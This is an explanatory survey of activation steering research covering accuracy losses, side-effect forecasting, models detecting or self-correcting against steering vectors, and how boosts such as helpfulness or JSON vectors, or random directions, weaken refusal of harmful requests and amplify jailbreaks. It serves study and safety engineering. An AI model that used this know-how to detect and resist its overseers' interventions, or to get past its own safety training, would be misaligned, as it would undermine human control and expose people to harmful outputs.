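An autoencoder cannot reconstruct activations perfectly, so the reconstruction itself might cause the drop in accuracy seen with boosting. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues ran Phi-3 Mini on reconstructed activations without a boost. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points, and accuracy on the other two tests rose slightly. When they boosted a feature, they also added the reconstruction error back. Reconstruction therefore explains almost none of the drop in accuracy from boosting.

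The choice of feature explains much more. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with two refusal features. Each made the model refuse 76.5% of harmful WildGuard requests, but at different strengths.

| Setting | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.9% |
| Feature 22992 clamped to 2.5 | 62.0% | 52.8% | 38.9% |
| Feature 28305 clamped to 2 | 63.4% | 67.3% | 76.6% |

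Two features increased refusals by the same amount, but one lowered GSM8K accuracy by 40 points and the other by only 2. Strength mattered just as much, since raising the better feature's strength from 2 to 3 reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 7.1%.

The losses also occur with features other than refusal. Boosting a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini could reduce accuracy even more than boosting the refusal feature. The model also stated falsehoods fluently, for example that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

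Clamping the feature on every input also affects answers to harmless questions, so O'Brien and colleagues tried clamping it only when a classifier judged a prompt unsafe. This avoided much of the damage on harmless prompts, but refusals of harmful requests rose by 28 points instead of 38 because the classifier missed some of those requests. When the classifier does trigger the boost, the answer is no better than it would be with constant clamping.

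They also tried multiplying the feature's existing value, which should have no effect on prompts where the feature is absent. Multiplying by 100 slightly increased refusals of harmless requests but did not affect accuracy. MMLU accuracy dropped drastically at factors above 500, probably because the feature is weakly active even on exam questions and a factor that large makes it strongly active.

These experiments suggest that most of the loss comes from the direction and size of the boost. The researchers did not test a random direction as a control, so it is less clear how much damage a boost of that size would do in any direction. Layer 6 may also be an unusually bad place to boost, because the disturbance passes through most of the model. The small losses that Goyal and Daumé report fit this explanation, since they adjusted each vector's strength and position on separate validation questions.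 But they also used different models, avoided SAE features and aimed to reduce refusals, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause.

### Whether models notice and resist a boost

Boosting would be less reliable if models could detect and counteract it. *Steering Awareness* added concept vectors to seven models and asked each whether anyone had altered its activations. Without special training, the models detected at most about 8% of the boosts. After fine-tuning on 500 concepts, the best model detected 95.5% of boosts for concepts it had not trained on and named the concept in 71% of cases. None of the seven models reported a boost when no vector had been added.

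In theory, how easy a boost is to detect depends on its signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = *α* × √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

Here *α* is the strength, *v* is the steering vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how ordinary activations vary. A boost should be easier to detect when it is stronger, or when it lies along a direction in which activations normally vary little. The trained version of Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing below a strength of 1 and more than 90% of boosts at a strength of 2. But it only recognised vectors similar to those from its training. It detected 1% of boosts when the vectors came from a method that gave quite different directions.

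Training models to detect boosts did not help them resist the effects. The researchers boosted wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five models they tested gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. One reason is that the models were more likely to become incoherent at high strengths before detection training. At a strength of 32, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent before the training, whereas trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A low rate of intended wrong answers can therefore reflect incoherence rather than resistance.

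Detection training was also costly in itself. It reduced the GSM8K accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 82.8% to 13.0%, with no boost applied.

Some models correct themselves without being trained to. In the body positions example, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the second still mentioned Snell's law, a rule about how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues found that this model restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 boosted answers, and that its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. For each of the four smaller models they tested, the final attempt was better in less than 1% of boosted answers. Without a boost, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

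A model can restart without detecting the boost, because it can read what it has already written. When an unboosted Llama 3.3 70B was given the beginnings of off-topic answers to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In a matched comparison, the boosted model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The boost evidently makes both restarting and recovering harder.

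The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The researchers kept the boost on and scored the relevance of the text in three situations. Continuations with no earlier text scored 8.7, those that followed an on-topic passage written without the boost scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a restart scored 54.5. Relevant earlier text therefore explains only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction may account for the rest, or something inside the model may counteract the boost.

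Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to the restarts. Twenty-six SAE features respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, and setting them to zero during boosting lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful corrections.

Instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% of answers and successful corrections to 14.8%. An ordinary system prompt about staying on topic might therefore partly undo a boost the engineer wants to keep.

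These rates may not carry over to useful boosts. McKenzie and colleagues boosted irrelevant features until the answers went wrong, whereas a moderate boost to caution gives a model less to correct. They did not test safety-related features, and they counted only explicit restarts, so they may have missed other recoveries. All five models date from 2024. The largest corrected itself most often, so newer and larger models might do so more, but the researchers could not separate the effect of size from the effects of design or training. Engineers should therefore test a boost on long answers, using the system prompt planned for deployment, and check whether the behaviour lasts to the end.

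## Other behaviours that change along with the chosen one

A boosted model can write fluently and score as well as before on exams, yet still behave differently in unintended ways. Boosting conciseness, for example, may also lead the model to make fewer unprompted suggestions and give fewer examples. Most studies look for such changes with a few tests the researchers happened to choose. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues instead measured how steering each of several dozen behaviours changed all the others. They then tried to predict these changes without steering the model.

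### Measuring every behaviour against every other

The researchers listed 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, using analogies, writing unit tests and withholding dangerous details. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector from about 50 pairs of prompts in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They accepted a vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction.

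A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the model an opportunity to show it. A request to fix a sorting function leaves little room for empathy. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts that make a behaviour possible without telling the model to show it: ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset customers, creative writing, and requests on the border of harmful.

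Each vector's range of strengths, from suppression to boost, was the widest at which no sampled answer degenerated. Perplexity could rise by at most 20%, and at least 30% of the content had to be unique. In Qwen, the limit lay between 0.3 and 0.8 of the activation norm, depending on the behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, it lay between 0.008 and 0.06, so even a strength of 0.1 would have been too high for every vector in that model.

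The researchers tried five evenly spaced strengths within each range and generated four answers per prompt at each strength. For 67 behaviours and 96 prompts, this comes to about 128,000 answers per model. Gemma-4-31B, a separate and larger model, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased. The effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B is then

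Δ(A → B) = *w* × *M*

where *M* is the average slope of B's score over all the prompts and *w* is the width of A's range of strengths. Ong and colleagues arrange these effects in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They treat an effect as zero if it could easily be due to chance, after correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
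|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a side effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Size exceeded by the largest tenth | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The median side effect is small on a four-point scale. It is measured from the strongest suppression to the strongest boost, so boosting from zero should produce about half as much change if the response is linear. But a typical vector has more than twenty side effects, and some are large. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to explain its policies when it declines a request raised its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points, and steering it to add security checks to code raised that score by 0.92.

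Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, although the researchers ran this control in just six cases. When they rebuilt the matrix from each half of the prompts, the effects ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86. The straight lines are an approximation. A test for curvature rejected them for 12% to 23% of prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but the curves were slight.

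The judge is a bigger source of doubt. A second model from a different family largely agreed with the judge on the answers it rescored (a correlation of 0.93), but two language models can share the same misconceptions. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings. The judge's ranking met the agreed standard of a 0.70 correlation with these ratings for only four behaviours: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. It did not meet the standard for initiative, which features in several of the largest side effects. The matrix is therefore better evidence of which scores change together than of how a person would experience the changes.

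### One pattern behind most of the changes

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models, which suggests that many side effects share a cause and that an engineer need not investigate every pair separately. At one end of this pattern, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up its explanations step by step, while at the other it writes punchy, minimal answers. Many vectors apparently make the model more elaborate or more terse, whatever else they do.

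To estimate how many patterns matter, the researchers use the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ *σₖ*²)² / Σ *σₖ*⁴

where *σₖ* is the size of pattern *k*. Five patterns of equal size would give exactly 5, and a single pattern would give 1. After putting the behaviours on a common scale, Ong and colleagues got between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries of the matrix.

The researchers tested in two ways whether the judge simply gives long answers higher scores for everything from thoroughness to empathy. In answers generated without steering, the main pattern in the scores explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance, so the judge's habits alone do not produce it. Length explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects. Still, the vectors that pushed hardest towards elaboration also lengthened answers most, with a correlation of about 0.93, so comparing the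 length of answers with and without a boost is a quick first check that needs no judge.

Answer length is less useful for explaining the remaining effects. Nearly half of the individual side effects were due more to something other than the main pattern. In the Gemma models, so were most of the side effects on safety behaviours, measured by their combined squared size, while in Qwen the main pattern accounted for about 60% of them. An engineer who keeps a Gemma model's answers at their normal length could therefore remove much of the visible change but leave most of the safety side effects in place.

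### Why similar vectors can have opposite effects

Engineers often try to predict side effects by comparing steering vectors by cosine similarity. This seems reasonable given the toy model from the beginning, where boosting caution raised formality by 1 because their directions overlap. Boosting formality would also raise caution by 1, because the dot product of the two directions is the same in either order.

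This rule often fails in real models. In Gemma-3-4B, boosting thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but boosting uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. One possible reason is that a thorough answer includes caveats, whereas an answer focused on doubts contains less other information. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). Most of these results remained when each pair was tested more strictly.

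No measure of similarity can get these pairs right. If *f* is any such measure, then

*f*(A, B) = *f*(B, A)

so it gives the same forecast for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. When the true effects have opposite signs, at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong. More data or a better formula for similarity cannot fix this.

Cosine similarity also predicted side effects poorly across the whole matrix. Ong and colleagues tested this by repeatedly leaving out one behaviour and predicting its side effects from those of the others.

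| Variance in side effects explained | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The best variant for the Gemma models was whitening, which first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, while ordinary cosine similarity was best for Qwen. The engineer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use. The popular safety check of looking for a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector also failed, because refusals did not rise more when the similarity was higher.

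### Forecasting a side effect before boosting

A forecast that allows for asymmetry has to represent the boosted behaviour differently from the affected one. Ong and colleagues use a steering vector for the boosted behaviour and a probe for the affected one. The probe is a simple formula that estimates the behaviour's score from the activations. It only has to detect the behaviour in ordinary text, so they could build one even for behaviours that no vector could control.

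They first generated between 1,288 and 2,039 answers per model without steering, recorded the activations at two layers and had the judge score the answers. The earlier layer is the one where an engineer would add the vector, and the later one is four or five layers further on. They trained the probes on the later layer. Then they fitted a matrix *W*, the propagation map, which predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Multiplying a steering vector *v* by *W* estimates what the boost will have become by the time it reaches the later layer. The forecast for behaviour B when the engineer boosts A is

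forecast(A → B) = (*Wv*_A) · *r*_B

where *r*_B is the probe for B. A positive result means that B should increase, and a negative one that it should decrease.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this allows opposite signs. Suppose *W* turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1), and that one probe returns the first number and the other returns the second.

| Boosted behaviour | Vector added | Vector at the later layer | Thoroughness | Uncertainty disclosure |
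|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| Uncertainty disclosure | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Each of the two boosts increases the behaviour it targets, and their side effects have opposite signs. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so someone judging by cosine similarity would expect no side effects.

To test the method, the researchers used it to rank each vector's side effects and compared the result with the measured ranking. They included only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in ordinary text, 37 to 46 per model. The table shows the average rank correlations.

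| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full method beat the alternatives but fell far short of the limit. With all 67 behaviours included, its correlations dropped to between 0.22 and 0.30, and on Gemma-3-12B it did slightly worse than the probe without the map. The probes seem to be the weak point, since they were trained on ordinary text and evidently miss much of what matters in a boosted model. Replacing the map's estimate with the actual change in activations helped little, but refitting the probes on measured side effects raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70.

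The researchers emphasise that, among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast correctly predicted an increase or a decrease in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. But cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and in a matched comparison the difference from the full method could have been due to chance. Cosine similarity can therefore still indicate the direction of a side effect when two vectors are very similar. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours with no working vector.

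The forecast also misses most of the largest side effects. The top tenth of the forecasts contained only about a fifth of the side effects that turned out to be in the largest tenth, though the forecast got the direction right for at least 90% of those. An engineer who checked the top half of the forecasts would catch 62% to 69% of the largest effects. Knowing which behaviours change easily regardless of what is steered works better for finding the largest effects, but it requires measurements from other vectors in the same model.

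The forecast saves less work for one vector than for many. Measuring one vector's side effects directly takes 96 × 20 = 1,920 answers, about as many as the forecaster needs for training. An engineer with one candidate may as well measure its side effects directly, but with fifty she can train the forecaster once and use it to choose which ones to test. The length of *Wv* can also help her choose, since it roughly ranks vectors by their total side effects. After allowing for differences in strength, this ranking held in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen but was uncertain in Gemma-3-4B.

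### Screening SAE features

The same question arises when choosing among thousands of SAE features. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether simple facts about a feature predict how cleanly it steers, using 300 features in each of four models ranging in size from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B.

Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of a set of Wikipedia passages and measured two things. Stability is how similarly the boost changes the next-token scores from one passage to another, much like the consistency that Hoang and colleagues measured by removing features. With *c*ᵢ for the change in passage *i* and *c̄* for the average change, it is the average over all passages of

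| cos(*c*ᵢ, *c̄*) |

Collateral spread is the number of other SAE features, a few layers later, that change by more than a small threshold when a feature is boosted. Duan usually divides this number by the size of the boost's effect on the next-token scores, because otherwise a feature with no effect would get the best possible score.

The predictors come from the unboosted model. They include how often the feature fires, which other features fire with it, how much similar directions crowd its own, and how much adding its direction at the very end of the model would change the next-token scores. The table shows how well the predictors, excluding how strongly the feature fires, ranked features they had not been fitted on. For this test, Duan used the plain count of disturbed features and a version of stability that also penalises reversed effects. The last column shows which measure improved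 when Duan picked the features with the best predicted scores and tried them on new passages.

| Model | Stability | Collateral count | Strongest single predictor | Improved on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.554 | 0.556 | Crowding | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.613 | Effect on next-token scores | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.381 | Size of the encoder's vector | Spread, slightly |
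| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.631 | Effect on next-token scores | Spread |

In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy. In Gemma, the difference was only 4%. Each group had 25 to 32 features, so the exact differences are uncertain. The best predictor also varied between models, and even within Llama it changed from spread to stability when Duan switched to an autoencoder with four times as many features.

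Duan's screening saves less work than the title suggests, because its predictions rely on features that someone has already boosted and measured. Ong and colleagues train their forecaster without steering anything. Since the useful predictors differ between settings, an engineer would probably have to repeat the boosting and measuring for each new model or autoencoder. The screening could still save effort when there are thousands of features to choose from.

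Spread is also only an indirect measure of how behaviour changes. A boost that changes ten features related to punctuation may matter less than one that changes a single feature for honesty. A feature with low spread may do nothing useful, so screening is best used as a tiebreaker between features that already change the target behaviour in the right direction.

### Which behaviours change most easily

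The 67 behaviours in the cross-effect matrix mostly concern style and helpfulness. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, covers side effects on safety more broadly, combining 17 datasets in seven areas. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each time aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias, or make the model comply with harmful requests, and then measured the effects in the other areas.

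They summarise the side effects as "entanglement", the root mean square of the changes across all datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √( (1/*n*) × Σ (score with steering − score without)² )

Squaring stops increases and decreases from cancelling out, but the result doesn't show which datasets changed or by how much. With 16 datasets, a 5-point change in every one gives an entanglement of 5, and so does a 20-point change in one with no change in the rest.

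Social behaviours were among the most affected, whatever the researchers steered. These were sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Performance on them fell by as much as 76%. Moral and political judgement also changed a lot, while side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%.

Reasoning scores stayed stable in Siu and colleagues' study, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found losses in maths. Siu and colleagues used a filter meant to reject settings that altered the model's predictions too much on ordinary instructions. Without it, entanglement often more than doubled. The filter may explain some of the difference between the results, but the two studies also used different vectors and tests.

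Both benchmarks suggest that almost any boost can easily disturb certain behaviours. In the cross-effect matrix, the affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%. An engineer can therefore test a standard set of sensitive behaviours, such as sycophancy, initiative and political views, after every boost. This works better than testing only behaviours that sound related to the target. In the 2024 bias study, for example, a feature labelled as being about gender changed the age bias score.

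The direction of a side effect is harder to generalise from one model to another. When Siu and colleagues steered against answers that contradict a supplied text, Gemma became more left-leaning in its political choices and Llama more right-leaning. Steering against bias also changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Within the Qwen family, however, harmfulness steering affected social behaviours most at all three sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

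Side effects also depend on how the researcher obtained the vector. Two methods improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by about 50%. One of them, which takes the main axis of variation in the activations, also made the model contradict a supplied text less often. The other, from Panickssery and colleagues, made it do so more often. An engineer who replaces one vector with another for the same trait should therefore repeat the tests for side effects.

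### When a bias score improves for the wrong reason

Side effects can go unnoticed even in the score for the behaviour being changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 machine learning workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared steering against social bias in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering made stereotyped outputs less likely in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly made unrelated outputs less likely.

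A combined score can improve even when the model produces stereotypes as often as before. Suppose a model finishes a sentence with a stereotyped ending 50% of the time, a non-stereotyped one 30% of the time and an irrelevant one 20% of the time. A boost cuts irrelevant endings to 5% and raises non-stereotyped ones to 45%. The stereotyped share of relevant endings falls from 62.5% to 52.6%, so a score based on that share improves, although the model still gives stereotyped endings 50% of the time.

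The researchers use "intervention fidelity" to mean how well steering changes what the engineer meant it to change. They hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more in some directions than in others, which would entangle unrelated behaviours. Other effects of fine-tuning could also be responsible. The finding matters because the chatbots people use are fine-tuned. A simple remedy is to report the probability of each kind of answer separately instead of a single bias score.

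### Stronger boosts and unfamiliar prompts

A vector's side effects vary with the steering strength and the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. They scored how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept, and tracked losses in fluency, relevance, skills and safety as they raised the strength. Stronger expression generally came with larger losses. With one method, the larger model's concept score rose by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while the other measures fell by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

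An average score across behaviours depends on how much weight each one gets. The same average could result from a small fall in fluency, which may be acceptable in exchange for a large gain in the target behaviour, or from a serious fall in safety. Engineers therefore need the separate scores, especially when comparing two boosting strengths.

Yang and colleagues also chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The boost often still produced the concept, but the answers tended to lose more relevance and fluency than in English. Testing only whether the concept still appears in another language would miss this extra loss.

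The cross-effect matrix does not reliably show how much side effects vary between kinds of request. Ong and colleagues could reproduce the average effect for a pair of behaviours well, but in Gemma-3-4B the part specific to one prompt set correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data. More prompts per set might reveal stable differences. It is also unclear whether commercial models have as many side effects or the same ones, because Ong and colleagues' largest model has 12 billion parameters and the largest in the other three main comparisons have between 8 and 9 billion. An engineer with a larger model would need to rerun these tests on it, with the strength, languages and kinds of request she expects in use.

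## Effects on refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for malware or scam emails. Boosting a feature unrelated to safety can make a model refuse more or fewer of these requests. Researchers usually measure the change with the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The attack may be the plain request or a jailbreak, a prompt reworded to get past the model's safety training.

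In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two boosts that a company might well add to a product. One made the model more willing to help, and the other made it answer in JSON, a text format that other software can read. They built both vectors from harmless data only. Both boosts worked. In Gemma-7B-it, for example, the first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%.

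Both boosts also weakened refusal on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, the helpfulness boost raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the JSON boost raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. An automated jailbreak method succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat 77% of the time without a boost, 88.75% with the JSON boost and 95% with the helpfulness boost. Two other jailbreak methods also did better against the boosted model, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10% to 14% means two more successes.

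One would expect a vector that reduces refusals of harmless requests to also reduce refusals of harmful ones. The JSON result is more surprising, since a file format has no obvious link to safety. To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues examined the first words of the reply and the activations that represent the request.

### The first few tokens

A model picks each token in light of the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse, and one that starts with "Sure" usually goes on to answer. The probability of a whole reply is

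P(reply | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

According to the shallow safety alignment hypothesis, safety training mostly changes how a model begins its responses. If so, a boost that makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal can let it give a harmful answer, even though its weights are unchanged.

A boost and a jailbreak can have a larger effect together than either has alone. Suppose, for example, that the boost adds 2 to the score of a compliant opening relative to a refusing one, which multiplies the odds of compliance by about 7.4.

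| Request | Chance of compliance without the boost | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Jailbreak | 10% | 45% |

The same push has little effect on the plain request, which the model was almost certain to refuse, but a large effect on the jailbreak. An engineer who tests a boosted model only on plain requests could therefore miss most of the danger.

To see where in a reply a boost has its effect, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful replies that another model had written and compared the next-token probabilities of the boosted and unboosted models at each position. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

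KL = Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two versions give to the same token. It is zero when the versions agree completely. The difference was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly settled at a lower level.

This fits the hypothesis but is not strong evidence for it. Once a harmful reply is under way, both versions can predict much of the rest from the text so far, so the difference would probably shrink anyway. The measurement also doesn't show that the early difference causes the harmful answers. A direct test would be to give both versions the same opening and check whether the boost still had an effect.

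### Harmful requests move towards harmless ones

A model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and a simple linear formula can tell the two groups apart at every layer with high accuracy. Suppose the model refuses when a score of this kind is above some threshold. With *h* for the activation and *w* for the direction that separates the groups, adding a steering vector *v* at strength *α* changes the score to

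*w* · (*h* + *αv*) = *w* · *h* + *α*(*w* · *v*)

The last term is the same for every request. If the model refuses requests that score above 0, and a harmful request scores 3 and a harmless one −3, a boost that lowers every score by 4 moves them to −1 and −7. The scores are still 6 apart, but the model now answers both requests. A vector for JSON can do this if its direction happens to overlap with *w*, much as the caution vector in the toy model overlapped with formality.

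Xiong and colleagues used t-SNE to map the activations at a late layer in two dimensions, then drew a line separating harmful from harmless requests. With the helpfulness boost, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, and with the JSON boost 58.2% did. These percentages are only suggestive, because t-SNE distorts distances and the model doesn't use the line. The two boosts moved almost the same share of requests across the line, but the helpfulness boost caused the largest drops in refusal, so a request's position on the map evidently doesn't determine whether the model refuses it.

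### Overlap with the refusal direction

The idea that refusal depends on a direction goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding more of it made the model refuse even harmless ones. A steering vector should therefore weaken refusal if it points partly against this direction and strengthen refusal if it points partly along it.

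Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested how steering affects refusal in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used mean-difference vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and the 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers wrapped the requests in simple jailbreak templates, the rate rose by up to 57 points with some vectors and fell by up to 50 with others.

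A trait's effect on compliance with harmful requests was hard to predict from its name. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models comply more, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems and one for opposing LGBTQ rights made them comply less.

The researchers then compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to the refusal direction *r*. For each model they fitted the line

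change in attack success per unit of strength = *γ*₀ + *γ*₁ × cos(*v*, *r*)

In five of the six models, the similarity explained at least 85% of the variance. For the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, *γ*₁ was −193, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. Within the Qwen family, the line got steeper as the models got larger. Larger models may be more sensitive, but the researchers did not normalize the vectors, so a unit of strength may also have been a bigger push in the larger models.

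The fit is impressive, but judging from the published statistics, it used only about nine vectors per model. The figures come from the jailbreak template that showed the clearest effect, and the main analysis did not include random vectors for comparison. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, similarity explained only 2% of the variance.

A further experiment suggests that the overlap is only part of the cause. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may restore what they removed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) concludes that no single known direction captures the part of a vector that damages safety, but finds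 that this part can be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour.

Ong and colleagues found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusal. Across 26 vectors in Gemma-3-4B, the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.24. Two features of their test help to explain this result. Gemma-3-4B is close in size to the one model in which Li and colleagues found no relationship either, and Ong and colleagues scored refusal on borderline requests without jailbreaks, where Li and colleagues' vectors had much smaller effects. An engineer can treat a strongly negative similarity as a warning, at least in larger models, but a similarity near zero does not show that a vector is safe.

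### Random directions

Similarity near zero does not guarantee safety, because random vectors can be harmful even though they are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/√*d* with any given direction. For Llama 3.1 8B, where *d* is 4,096, that is 0.016. A random boost three quarters as long as the activation would therefore shift the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1% of the activation's length.

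*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that boosting random vectors can make models comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested each of 1,000 random directions on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The models had answered none of these requests without a boost. The boost strength was 0.75 times the activation norm for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5-7B, levels at which accuracy on MMLU held up. Llama complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen in 3.8%. A judge model counted incoherent replies as safe, so they do not raise these figures.

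The researchers also boosted 1,000 SAE features in Llama, and the overall rate was again 4.6%. One feature, for Portuguese, made the model reply in Portuguese as intended but also turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Some of the features that broke refusal most often had harmless labels such as "brand identity", so a harmless label doesn't mean a feature is safe to boost. The harmful features they checked had a cosine similarity close to zero with the refusal direction. The paper's conclusion gives higher rates (10% for random vectors in Qwen and 11% for SAE features in Llama), so the exact rates are uncertain.

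This damage is hard to find by testing. Even the most harmful feature broke refusal on fewer than half of the requests, and a feature that broke it on one request usually didn't on others. In Llama, random vectors produced compliance with 13% of requests about fraud but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. A boosted model may well refuse all ten harmful requests in a test and still comply with others.

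Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a boost can interfere with how the model builds up a refusal from layer to layer, without acting on the refusal direction itself. They did not test this explanation directly, but it would fit with Li and colleagues' finding that most of the effect remains after removing the boost's overlap with the refusal direction.

Random vectors seem much less harmful in the study by Ong and colleagues, where they changed judged scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. This is probably mostly because the two studies measured different things. If 4.6% of replies to harmful requests flipped from refusal to compliance, and each flip moved the refusal score by the full 3 points, the average over harmful requests would change by 0.14. But only 16 of Ong and colleagues' 96 prompts were borderline harmful, so the average over all 96 would change by about 0.02. Many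 of those 16 were also innocent questions that only sound dangerous, so there were even fewer refusals to break.

Fitting a straight line to refusal rates from suppression to boost can completely hide damage to refusal. If adding a random vector breaks a few refusals and subtracting it breaks about as many, the line is flat. Damage that depends on the size of the push and not its direction would produce this pattern.

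Strength may also explain some of the difference. Ong and colleagues probably ran this control in Gemma-3-4B, where even 7.5 times the normal strength is only 0.06 to 0.45 of the activation norm, below the 0.5 to 0.75 that Korznikov and colleagues used. The choice of model could matter too, but nobody has run both tests on the same model at the same strength. The two findings are compatible, since a random push can leave a model's average behaviour almost unchanged and still occasionally make it answer a request it would have refused.

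### Refusing harmless requests

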